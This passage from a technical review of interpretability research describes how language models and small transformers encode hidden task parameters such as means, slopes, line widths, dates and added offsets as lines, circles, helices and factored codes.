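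The curved route has a built-in advantage, because it passes through the average state for lists whose mean really is 500. The failure of the straight route is more informative, because a straight code would have been good enough for this task. Apart from terms that are the same for every number n, the logarithm of a normal distribution is

log p(n) = (μ/σ²) n − (1/(2σ²)) n².

The model's output layer computes each number's score as a linear function of the last hidden state, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the prediction. A state of the form c + (μ/σ²)v could therefore produce every mean exactly, if c supplied the n² term and v raised each number's score in proportion to n. For a fixed σ, these states lie on an evenly spaced line, and the point halfway between 300 and 700 gives a mean of 500 with σ unchanged. Llama evidently uses some other code, although it could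 compensate for the rescaling just before its output layer in directions that don't affect the scores.

The way the model builds its prediction may explain this. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' predictions for such lists resembled kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump around each number seen and adds the bumps together. If hidden states add up in a similar way, the point halfway between the states for 300 and 700 is the state for a list that takes half its numbers from each distribution. Such a list has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) = 224, which would account for the excess width. Its distribution would also have two humps, near 300 and 700. The shape of the steered output could therefore distinguish an even mixture from an intermediate value, which a single prediction often can't do with coins or circles.

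When the researchers steered with the probes, moving along the difference between the weight vectors for means of 700 and 300 also widened the output. Moving along the interpolated weight vectors kept the width near 100, but only for means between 300 and 500.

### When the mean changes partway

In another experiment, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adapted quickly, while its predicted width grew and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. During the transition, the hidden states left the curve of means and passed through a region of high uncertainty.

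An ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would adapt far more slowly than the model. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, this observer would still predict a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would adapt faster, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model departs from Bayesian inference in general. When the list switched back and forth many times, the model adjusted faster to later switches, which suggests that it learned to expect them.

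Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the state for a new pair (μ, σ) by starting at (500, 100) and adding the displacement for μ from one curve and the displacement for σ from the other, but the predictions missed the true average states. The straight code above would fail the same test even though it is flat, because its coefficient μ/σ² depends on both parameters. For μ = 300 and σ = 50, adding the two displacements in that code would give a mean of 450 instead of 300. The failure therefore doesn't imply that the sheet of states for all pairs is curved.

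### The slope of a regression line

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) asked how to establish that a network uses a hidden quantity. They began with in-context regression, in which each sequence lists pairs (x, wx) that share a slope w between −0.75 and 0.75. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers.

A network can solve this task without computing w. After one pair (x₁, y₁), it could compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, but it could also get the same answer from (x₂/x₁)y₁, without computing w at any step. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a network encodes w.

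To look for it, they developed a "Taylor probe", which searches for a combination a₁w + a₂w² + … that a linear readout of the hidden state can match. Most of the larger networks encoded w itself, many of the smaller ones did not encode it at all, and three showed signs of encoding w². Adding powers above the second made no real difference.

Kantamneni and colleagues then proposed four criteria for saying that a network uses a quantity:

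- the hidden states encode it
- the network performs better when the encoding is better
- the quantity explains almost all the variance of some hidden state
- changing the quantity inside the hidden state changes the output as predicted.

For the third criterion, they reversed the probe and predicted the hidden state from w and w². This fits states of the form c + wu + w²v, which lie on a parabola, or on a line if v is zero. Unlike the Taylor probe, the reverse probe therefore tests the shape of the code. It often explained much of the variance, which they took as weak causal evidence because a network is unlikely to encode something so strongly without using it. The moving discs of Brodjian and colleagues are a reason for caution, because most of the variance there seemed to matter little to the prediction.

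For the fourth criterion, they used the reverse probe to write w = 0.5 into every sequence. This worked fully in four of the 25 networks, partly in five, and not at all in 16. Many of the failures are unsurprising because small networks often had no encoding of w to change. In the networks that encoded w², the outputs corresponded to slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, which would be expected if the edited part of the state held the size of w but not its sign.

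### The frequency of an oscillator

They applied the same criteria to a mass on a spring. Each sequence gives its position x and velocity v at equal time steps Δt, and the frequency ω and the step Δt are both hidden. Without friction, the next state is exactly

x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt).

The coefficients of x and v form a 2 × 2 matrix, called a matrix exponential, that stays the same throughout the sequence. A network that infers this matrix can predict each state from the one before. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with two standard approximations that work well only for small time steps.

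| Measure, without friction | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the state is replaced | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The matrix exponential has the best result in every row. The test in the last row is easy to pass, but replacing states with ones computed from the matrix also gave errors about ten times smaller than the other two methods. When the researchers changed Δt or ω and recomputed the states, the networks' predictions changed accordingly.

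A simpler method could leave much the same traces. The exact solution also satisfies

next state = 2cos(ωΔt) × current state − previous state,

so a network that looks back two steps needs only one number, cos(ωΔt). That number fills two of the matrix's four entries, so a network that used this recursion would also appear to encode part of the matrix. The recursion was not among the three candidates, and the paper allows that the networks may use other methods as well. With friction, the largest share of variance explained by the matrix falls from 0.78 to 0.16, and Kantamneni and colleagues caution against generalizing. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) still considers it unclear which kinds of dynamics transformers can represent faithfully.

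The oscillator also shows that a code can be linear in one quantity but not in another. For a fixed frequency, the entries of the matrix trace a closed loop as the time step Δt grows from zero to one full period. A code that is linear in the matrix therefore forms a ring as Δt varies.

### The width of a column of text

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production language model, decides where to break lines. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The width is the latent task parameter, and each line narrows the range of possible widths. If a line has 47 characters and the next word has five letters, the word and its space would have brought the line to 53, so the width must be between 47 and 52. By the third line, the model puts newlines in the right places with high probability.

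The model also has to track how many characters are already on the current line. This count changes with every token, so it isn't a task parameter, but the model needs it to use the line width. A linear probe early in the network recovers the count with an R² of 0.985. Even so, the average states for the 150 counts follow the twisting curve in six dimensions described earlier, not a straight line.

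Two interventions show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Replacing its contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Several attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, each important head's output varies almost along a straight ray, and these outputs add up to a curve. The heads estimate the count mainly from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five first-layer heads already predict the count with an R² of 0.93.

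### Comparing two curves with attention

The model represents the line width on a separate curve, in the hidden states at newline tokens. To determine how much room is left, it has to compare the width k at an earlier newline with the count i at the current position. An attention head does this by applying one matrix to the current state and another to the earlier state, then taking the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more the head attends to that earlier position.

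If i and k were each stored along a single direction, the dot product would contain their product ik, perhaps with terms proportional to i and k. It would tend to grow with either number and would have no peak where the two nearly match. On a circle, the comparison is easy. If the count has the coordinates (cos ai, sin ai) and the width has (cos ak, sin ak), a head can rotate one of them by an angle aε, and the dot product becomes

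cos(a(k − i − ε)).

This is largest when k − i = ε, which means exactly ε characters remain, and it works for every width.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that "twist" the curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads attend strongly to the newline as the end of the line approaches. A single head's output is similar with 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Their summed outputs form a smooth, evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

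Last, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions with only moderate curvature, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary computed from average states distinguished real line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

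The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake by the model. The heads that attend to the previous newline sometimes also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

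How the model infers the line width is the least understood step. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how it combines evidence from several lines, for instance by taking the longest line so far or by averaging recent ones. They also did not study how it represents uncertainty about the count.

### Counting curves in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Linear probes reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.79 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2, which also places newlines poorly. In all the models except GPT-2, three components accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variance of the average states, so the curves seem to need fewer dimensions than in Claude. The study used only one line width, so it tested how the models represent the count but not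 how they represent the inferred width.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the curve's role in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main dimensions greatly increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to pull the states at one layer towards an ideal helix, without training on the model's output. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters.

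However, copying just the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one reduced the error only to 12.9, so a cleaner curve was not enough by itself. Training directly on the newlines reduced the error further, to 4.6, but hardly changed how well the states fitted the helix. The curve is necessary for the model to break lines well, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the hidden states.

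### Why bend the code?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a bent code keeps neighbouring values distinguishable without using many dimensions. Suppose a network must store 150 counts, each as a state vector of length at most 1. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the origin | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
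| Circle plus a second one turning five times as fast | 4 | 0.151 |
| A separate perpendicular direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

Adding two dimensions to the plain circle more than triples the distance between neighbouring counts, but it also makes some distant counts similar. In the third code, the cosine similarity between two counts falls to about −0.1 when they are 15 apart, then rises to 0.65 when they are 30 apart. Claude's states show a milder version of this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. In their toy models, the same pattern appears whenever they squeeze many values into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours similar. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't prove that training bends the curve for that reason.

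A straight line is enough to represent a quantity when the next step of the computation uses the quantity itself and its values are easy to tell apart. A network that has to multiply a slope w by x needs only w itself, and the larger regression networks mostly encode w linearly. The curves for the space left on a line and the length of the next word are much flatter, because both quantities matter only over a short range and the model can subtract one from the other with a linear readout once both are available at the same position.

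Llama-3.2's representation of the mean fits this account less well. Predicting a normal distribution doesn't require a bent representation, and the bend may reflect how the model represents the numbers themselves.

Resolution could also explain why Hong and colleagues' most closely spaced offsets formed something like a helix instead of a line. However, that network also differed from the others in ways other than spacing.

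## Periodic parameters: circles and helices

Offsets, means and line widths run from small to large, so a network can in principle store them along a line. A heading can't be stored that way, because after 359 degrees it returns to 0. Suppose a network stores each heading θ as a single number f(θ) that changes continuously with θ. As θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) ends at minus its starting value, so it must be zero for some θ, and there two opposite headings have the same code. A network can avoid this only if the code jumps somewhere, for example between 359 and 0 degrees, which puts two nearly identical headings at opposite ends of the line.

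Two coordinates solve the problem. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) gives every heading its own point, without a break, and equal turns cover equal distances. Turning by an angle φ is also a simple operation:

cos(θ + φ) = cos φ cos θ − sin φ sin θ

sin(θ + φ) = sin φ cos θ + cos φ sin θ.

If φ is constant, this is a fixed linear map, which a single layer of weights can apply. If φ varies, the network has to multiply the coordinates of two angles, which requires a nonlinear step.

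### Adding seven on three circles

The last digits of consecutive whole numbers repeat every 10. On a circle of period 10, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/10, so 3, 13 and 23 share a point. Adding a coordinate that grows with n turns the circle into a helix, where the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. The number 13 is then directly above 3, and 23 is directly above 13.

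Several circles can share one height coordinate. With periods 2, 5 and 10, adding 7 to 6 works as follows.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Turn for "add 7" | Angle of the answer | What the angle shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | remainder 3 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° | last digit 3 |

The height only has to be accurate to within 5 to distinguish 13 from 3 and 23. Periods 2 and 5 already determine the last digit, since 3 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The redundancy makes the digits easier to tell apart. Neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart on a period-10 circle of radius 1, and 2.40 apart on all three circles together.

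### Weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles in pretrained language models. To do this, they defined when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of the first case is latitude and longitude, and their example of the second is a code with a separate direction for each dog breed. All other features are irreducible.

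Real data rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so two scores measure how closely they fit. The separability index is how much information each part still gives about the other after the coordinates are rotated to make the two parts as independent as possible. On a circle this is always substantial, because knowing cos θ leaves at most two possible values of sin θ. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that a narrow band can contain. If each day of the week had its own direction, six of the seven days would have a value of zero along Monday's direction, so one band would hold 86 per cent of the points. If the days were at the corners of a heptagon, a band would hold at most two of them, or 29 per cent.

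However, a high separability index and a low mixture index don't imply a loop. The parabola (r, r²) is also irreducible, because its two coordinates depend on each other under any rotation. The definition therefore distinguishes curved codes from straight ones, but it doesn't establish whether the encoded quantity is periodic.

Engels and colleagues searched for candidates using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and scored the states rebuilt from each group. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and all three looked circular when plotted. The result for years is surprising because, unlike weekdays and months, they don't repeat in a cycle.

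The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

In Mistral and Llama, researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the state to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire hidden state from a prompt with the other day, and it usually worked better than copying all five principal components. The two coordinates in the circle's plane therefore contain nearly all the information about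 the day that later layers use.

In Mistral, "very early on Monday" shifted the state towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. This suggests that the model represents time continuously, including points between days, although *Spokes, not a Ring* disputes that interpretation.

### Numbers on a helix

The models may add two days to Monday by rotating the weekday circle two sevenths of a turn. To assess this, we need to know how the same models add ordinary numbers.

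In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-J, the hidden states for whole numbers vary strongly with periods 2, 5 and 10, and for numbers below 100 the first principal component changes roughly linearly with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore fitted the states with a generalized helix, a weighted sum of the number and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

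To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the state at that number's token with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer to a + b. They compared the helix with the true state and with three other approximations. The table shows each approximation's best result over all layers of GPT-J, as a percentage of the best result with the true state.

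| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than nine principal components, even though those components capture more of the variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. PCA does better on the other three tasks, so the states contain structure that the helix does not capture.

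Removing the helix's height coordinate lowers the result for addition only from 86 to 82 per cent, probably because the circle of period 100 already gives each number from 0 to 99 its own angle. For numbers in this range, the code is close to a set of circles with different periods.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, a method called the "Clock" algorithm in earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's state better than 27 principal components did.

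### Eight plus six is February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B also uses ordinary addition for calendar calculations. Given "six months after August", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying part of the hidden state between prompts. At layer 18, the researchers found a small subspace that carries the result of the calculation. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and such copies worked about as often as the model normally answers these questions correctly. Copying from a months question into a sum never made the model output a month. In over 60 per cent of cases, the model output the uncorrected total, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

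A model that added months by rotating around a 12-month circle would reach the same point for totals of 9 and 21, since both mean September. In Llama, the copied states for these totals led to different numbers. The model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the total to a month. When it gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", the copied state still contained the correct total, here 30, in 63 per cent of cases.

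Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to read sines and cosines of the total, then used them to change the total in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The useful periods included 2, 5 and 10, but not 7, 12 or 24, which supports the same account. They had to amplify these signals to ten times their natural size, which they take as a sign that the periodic features alone may not fully control later layers. They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, that perform the addition in all the tasks, with separate groups for different periods.

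The 12-month circle appears in Llama at the month's token throughout the network and at the last token from about layer 22. The search used only the top five principal components, so it could have missed a weaker circle at layer 18, but the separate answers for 9 and 21 don't depend on that search. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their experiments changed the day at a point where the model had not yet added anything, so they show that the model reads the day from the circle, but it could still add in base ten afterwards.

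### An offset inferred from examples

The number to be added is written out in all these prompts, but in add-k prompts the model has to infer it. Hu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five examples with the same offset k, between 1 and 30, followed by a new number. They then searched its 1,024 attention heads for a small set whose average outputs, added to a prompt without examples, would make the model add k.

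The search produced 33 heads, which further tests narrowed to three, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13. For the other 30, an average over all offsets worked nearly as well as the average for the correct offset, so they probably carry information about the format of the answer. With only the three heads carrying the offset, the model was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when it had five examples. Removing the offset from the three heads in ordinary five-example prompts lowered accuracy to 43 per cent, while doing the same to random sets of three from the other 30 usually had almost no effect.

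Each of the three heads outputs 128 numbers, but six principal components capture 97 per cent of the variance between offsets. Keeping only these six lowered accuracy from 79 to 76 per cent. Hu and colleagues looked for combinations of the six that follow pure waves as k changes, and found one each with periods 2, 5, 25 and 50, and two with period 10. They assign the four waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 to the units digit, and the two with periods 25 and 50 to the tens digit. They report that keeping either group of waves preserves its digit and removing the group destroys that digit.

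The evidence for true periodicity is much stronger for the fast waves. As k goes from 1 to 30, a wave of period 2 repeats 15 times and a wave of period 10 repeats three times. A wave of period 50 doesn't complete one cycle, so we can't distinguish it from a gentle bend, and PCA tends to produce such slow waves from any smoothly ordered path. The magnitude part of the code may therefore be a curved line instead of part of a large circle.

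The researchers also traced how the examples supply k. The heads take most of their information from the answer in each example, and the signal from a pair (x, y) matches the offset y − x even when the examples in a prompt have conflicting offsets. When all five examples have the same offset, variations in their signals tend to be negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as signals from later examples correcting errors in those from earlier ones.

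Hong and colleagues' small networks performed the same task with a much simpler code, in which the offsets usually lie along a straight line. Only the network with 32 closely spaced offsets separated odd from even values along something like a helix, which resembles Llama's wave of period 2. The reported plots show no sign of periods of 5 or 10. The small networks' data contains no numbers written in digits, so base ten has no special role in it, whereas Llama's training text is full of prices, dates and lists in which the last digit matters. This could plausibly explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and in the range of offsets tested.

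### How word statistics produce circles

Llama represents months on a circle even though it doesn't use a circle to add them, so the need to calculate is unlikely to be the main reason for the shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circular shape from how often words appear together.

Their argument starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector based only on the words that appear near it. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ the probability of word i. The normalized co-occurrence is

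Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Mᵢⱼ is zero if words i and j appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Training these models makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate Mᵢⱼ, so the co-occurrence table determines how the vectors are arranged.

Now suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and February appear together as often as November and December. Then Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), where the difference wraps around the year and C(d) = C(−d). Each row of the table is a shifted copy of the row above. If we multiply the table by a wave with k cycles per year, we get

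Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

Substituting j = i − d and expanding the cosine confirms this. The terms that contain sin(2πkd/12) cancel because C has the same value for d and −d. This leaves the original wave multiplied by λₖ, so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₖ. The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue.

The principal components of the month vectors are these eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. Up to a common factor, month i has the coordinates

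√λ₁ cos(2πi/12), √λ₁ sin(2πi/12), √λ₂ cos(4πi/12), √λ₂ sin(4πi/12), …

If co-occurrence falls smoothly with distance, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue left after centring removes the constant component, so the first two coordinates trace a circle. For instance, if C(d) = e^(−d/2), the first pair of waves accounts for 52 per cent of the variance and the second pair for 19 per cent. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show a circle, but the months would occupy all 11 dimensions available to 12 centred points.

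Years have a beginning and an end, so their waves don't fit a whole number of cycles. The first two components trace an open loop, which explains why the twentieth century can look circular in GPT-2. A linear probe can recover the year approximately from the slower waves, and each faster wave improves the estimate. The theory thus predicts a curved code that is linearly readable.

Real text satisfies the symmetry only approximately. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested it on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence at each distance between months explained 87 per cent of the variation across month pairs. The first four components of the month vectors matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months. The researchers also extend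 the argument to other symmetries and correctly predict, for example, that major and minor chords in Bach's chorales form interleaved circles.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle, in the correct order, in 1,000-dimensional vectors. The information must have come from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August. In their model, the seasonal signal grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only the 144 entries for pairs of months.

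### Correlated words and computed values

Statistical symmetry doesn't guarantee a circle, because the training objective matters too. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. With 10,000 words and only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for months formed a circle. Seasonal words lay near their months, so when "December" and "Christmas" appeared together, each helped the network reconstruct the other. As the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Karkada and colleagues' embeddings keep the circle even with as many dimensions as words, because they are trained to reproduce co-occurrences rather than individual words.

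Prieto and colleagues also found circles where the data contain no such correlations. They trained a network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face, and showed it each pair of numbers only once. It still learned sines and cosines. Keeping only the directions that encode them preserved 94 per cent accuracy, and removing those directions reduced it to 3 per cent. They call these value-coding features, because they represent a quantity that the network uses in a calculation. A circle in a PCA plot can therefore come from correlations between words or from the task itself.

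Co-occurrence explains little about a parameter inferred in context. In Hong and colleagues' data, each sequence has a single offset, so two different offsets never appear together. A co-occurrence table would therefore have the same value for every pair of different offsets, and the argument above would place them all at equal distances, like the corners of a simplex. This doesn't explain why 4 lies closer to 7 than to 46. The networks must have learned a line because of what they have to compute.

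Value coding fits that case better, but it doesn't predict the shape, since a network can add an offset using either a line or a set of circles. The shared periods in the work of Hu and colleagues and of Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a pretrained model might reuse its representation of written numbers for an inferred offset, but neither study tested whether the two are represented along the same directions.

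Making answers in the add-k task wrap around at 100, so that 99 plus 4 gives 3, would test the role of periodicity, because the offsets would then form a cycle. If inputs were drawn evenly from 0 to 99, every number would be equally common as an input and as an answer, whatever the offset. The averaged raw inputs would then be identical for all offsets, so a ring of task vectors could only come from training.

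*Learning to grok* (2024) reports a similar experiment on transformers that learn modular arithmetic from examples in the input. Networks trained on many tasks showed regular shapes in PCA plots of an attention head's features. With fewer training tasks, the shapes broke down and the networks failed on unfamiliar tasks. But those plots hold the examples fixed and vary the final pair of numbers, so they show the geometry of the inputs and don't establish whether the networks represent the hidden rule on a circle.

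## Two or more parameters at once

A line or a circle represents one parameter, but many sequences depend on several. A rectangular path has two side lengths, and a list of random numbers has a mean and a standard deviation. A network could give each parameter its own directions in activation space or encode each combination of values as a whole.

In a factored code, the hidden state for parameter values a and b has the form c + f(a) + g(b), where c is a fixed vector and f and g may each trace a line or a curve. Changing a from 1 to 2 then shifts the state by the same displacement for every b. In a joint code, that displacement depends on b. The sheet that Hong and colleagues found for rectangles may be factored, but we can't confirm this from a plot of two components. Llama's average states for lists of numbers are apparently not factored, because adding the displacements for the mean and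 the standard deviation gave states that differed from the true ones.

### Counting the dimensions

Suppose one hidden factor has 3 possible states and another, independent of it, has 4. A network that is uncertain about both could store a table with a probability for each of the 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. The entries must sum to 1, so 11 of them can vary freely. Or it could store one list of 3 probabilities and another of 4. Each list must sum to 1, so together they need only 2 + 3 = 5 dimensions. For N factors with d₁, d₂, …, d_N states, the counts are

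joint: d₁d₂…d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

With ten factors of three states each, the joint code needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored code needs 20.

If the beliefs about the 3-state and 4-state factors are independent, each entry in the joint table is a product aᵢbⱼ of one probability from each list. These tables form a curved surface with intrinsic dimension 5 and embedding dimension 11. The factored code flattens this surface, so its intrinsic and embedding dimensions are both 5.

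The factored code uses fewer dimensions, but it loses information when the beliefs about the factors are correlated. Take two factors with two states each, and let p and q be the probabilities that each is in its first state. The factored code stores the point (p, q) in a square. If we know nothing about either factor, the joint table is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If we know only that the two factors match, the table is (½, 0, 0, ½). The factored code stores (½, ½) in both cases, so it loses the information that the factors match.

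Latent task parameters often become correlated in this way. In a regression with unknown slope w and intercept c, the pair (x, y) = (2, 5) implies that 2w + c = 5. A steeper slope then means a lower intercept, which separate beliefs about w and c can't represent. Without noise, a second pair with a different x determines both values, so no correlation remains.

### Five generators in one stream

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which code a transformer learns. They started from the predictive vector, which generalizes the belief states of earlier work and contains everything the sequence so far reveals about its future. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entries give the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. Starting from an initial vector η₀, the predictive vector after tokens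 x₁ to x_ℓ is

η = η₀T⁽ˣ¹⁾…T⁽ˣˡ⁾ / (η₀T⁽ˣ¹⁾…T⁽ˣˡ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the entries sum to 1. Two contexts with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions at every later step.

The training sequences came from five generators running in parallel. Three were Mess3 generators, which emit one of three symbols at each step. The other two were Bloch walks, which emit one of four symbols and can't be described by any hidden Markov model with finitely many states. The predictive information for each generator fits in two dimensions. The network received each combination of five symbols as a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432, and nothing marked which tokens had a symbol in common. A joint code for this process varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored code in 5 × 2 = 10.

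After training, 11 principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. A factored code should need 10 components to reach this threshold, and a joint code should need 135. The main network's hidden states had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but networks with 480 dimensions were also close to the factored prediction. Linear regression recovered the predictive vector of every generator.

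To find out whether each generator had its own directions, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one generator while holding the other four fixed, then ran PCA on the resulting states. If the five sets of directions were perpendicular, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of all the states combined. They added up to 14, while the combined states had 12, so the directions were nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The separation was already present in the vectors the network assigns to its input tokens, which varied in about 12 dimensions, as expected if each three-symbol generator used two and each four-symbol generator used three.

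The output layer may help explain why the network factors its states. When the generators are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so

log p(token) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ + log p₅.

The output layer's scores act as log-probabilities, and the layer can easily add contributions from five separate subspaces. This would favour a factored code even in a network with unlimited capacity.

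In these generators, the belief about each hidden state corresponds exactly to a prediction for that generator's next symbol. The experiment shows how the network arranges predictive information, but it can't show whether that information represents a belief about a hidden cause or a forecast of the next symbol.

### When the generators are not independent

A factored code is lossless if the generators are independent, but it is enough for each token to update the belief about each generator separately. In one experiment, the symbol emitted by one generator determined which rules the next one followed. Each token revealed all five symbols, and therefore which rules applied, so the beliefs could still be updated separately. The network again needed only about 10 dimensions.

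Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by replacing tokens at random with probability ε. If one symbol in a token is very unlikely given its generator's history, the token is more likely to be a replacement, so the other four symbols are less reliable too. This makes the beliefs correlated, and only a code with more dimensions can capture the correlations.

At every noise level, up to ε = 0.5, the hidden states shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With little noise they stayed near 10 throughout training, and with more noise they later expanded. The paper interprets this as a built-in preference for factored codes, because the networks formed one even when it made their predictions worse.

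Networks could learn factored codes first without having a preference for them. Tracking each generator separately probably provides most of the improvement in prediction, and gradient descent often finds the largest improvements first. The 95 per cent threshold could also miss correlations that account for little variance, especially at low noise. Still, the results show that factored codes appear early and can persist when they are not optimal.

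Recurrent networks, which process a sequence in order, updating a single state at each step, gave similar but less consistent results. A plain recurrent network needed about 10 dimensions with 32 units and about 16 with 64 units.

### Many questions about one hidden point

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) studies parameters that stay fixed, unlike the generators' hidden states, which change at every step. In each trial, the network receives a series of noisy readings of a hidden point x with D coordinates. The readings first pass through a nonlinear function that scrambles the coordinates without losing information. The network must then answer N yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a boundary x lies on.

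Their theorem concerns networks that give the correct probability for every answer. It assumes that:

- the boundaries are flat in the space of hidden coordinates
- there are at least D questions, and the directions perpendicular to their boundaries span all D dimensions
- the readings contain noise.

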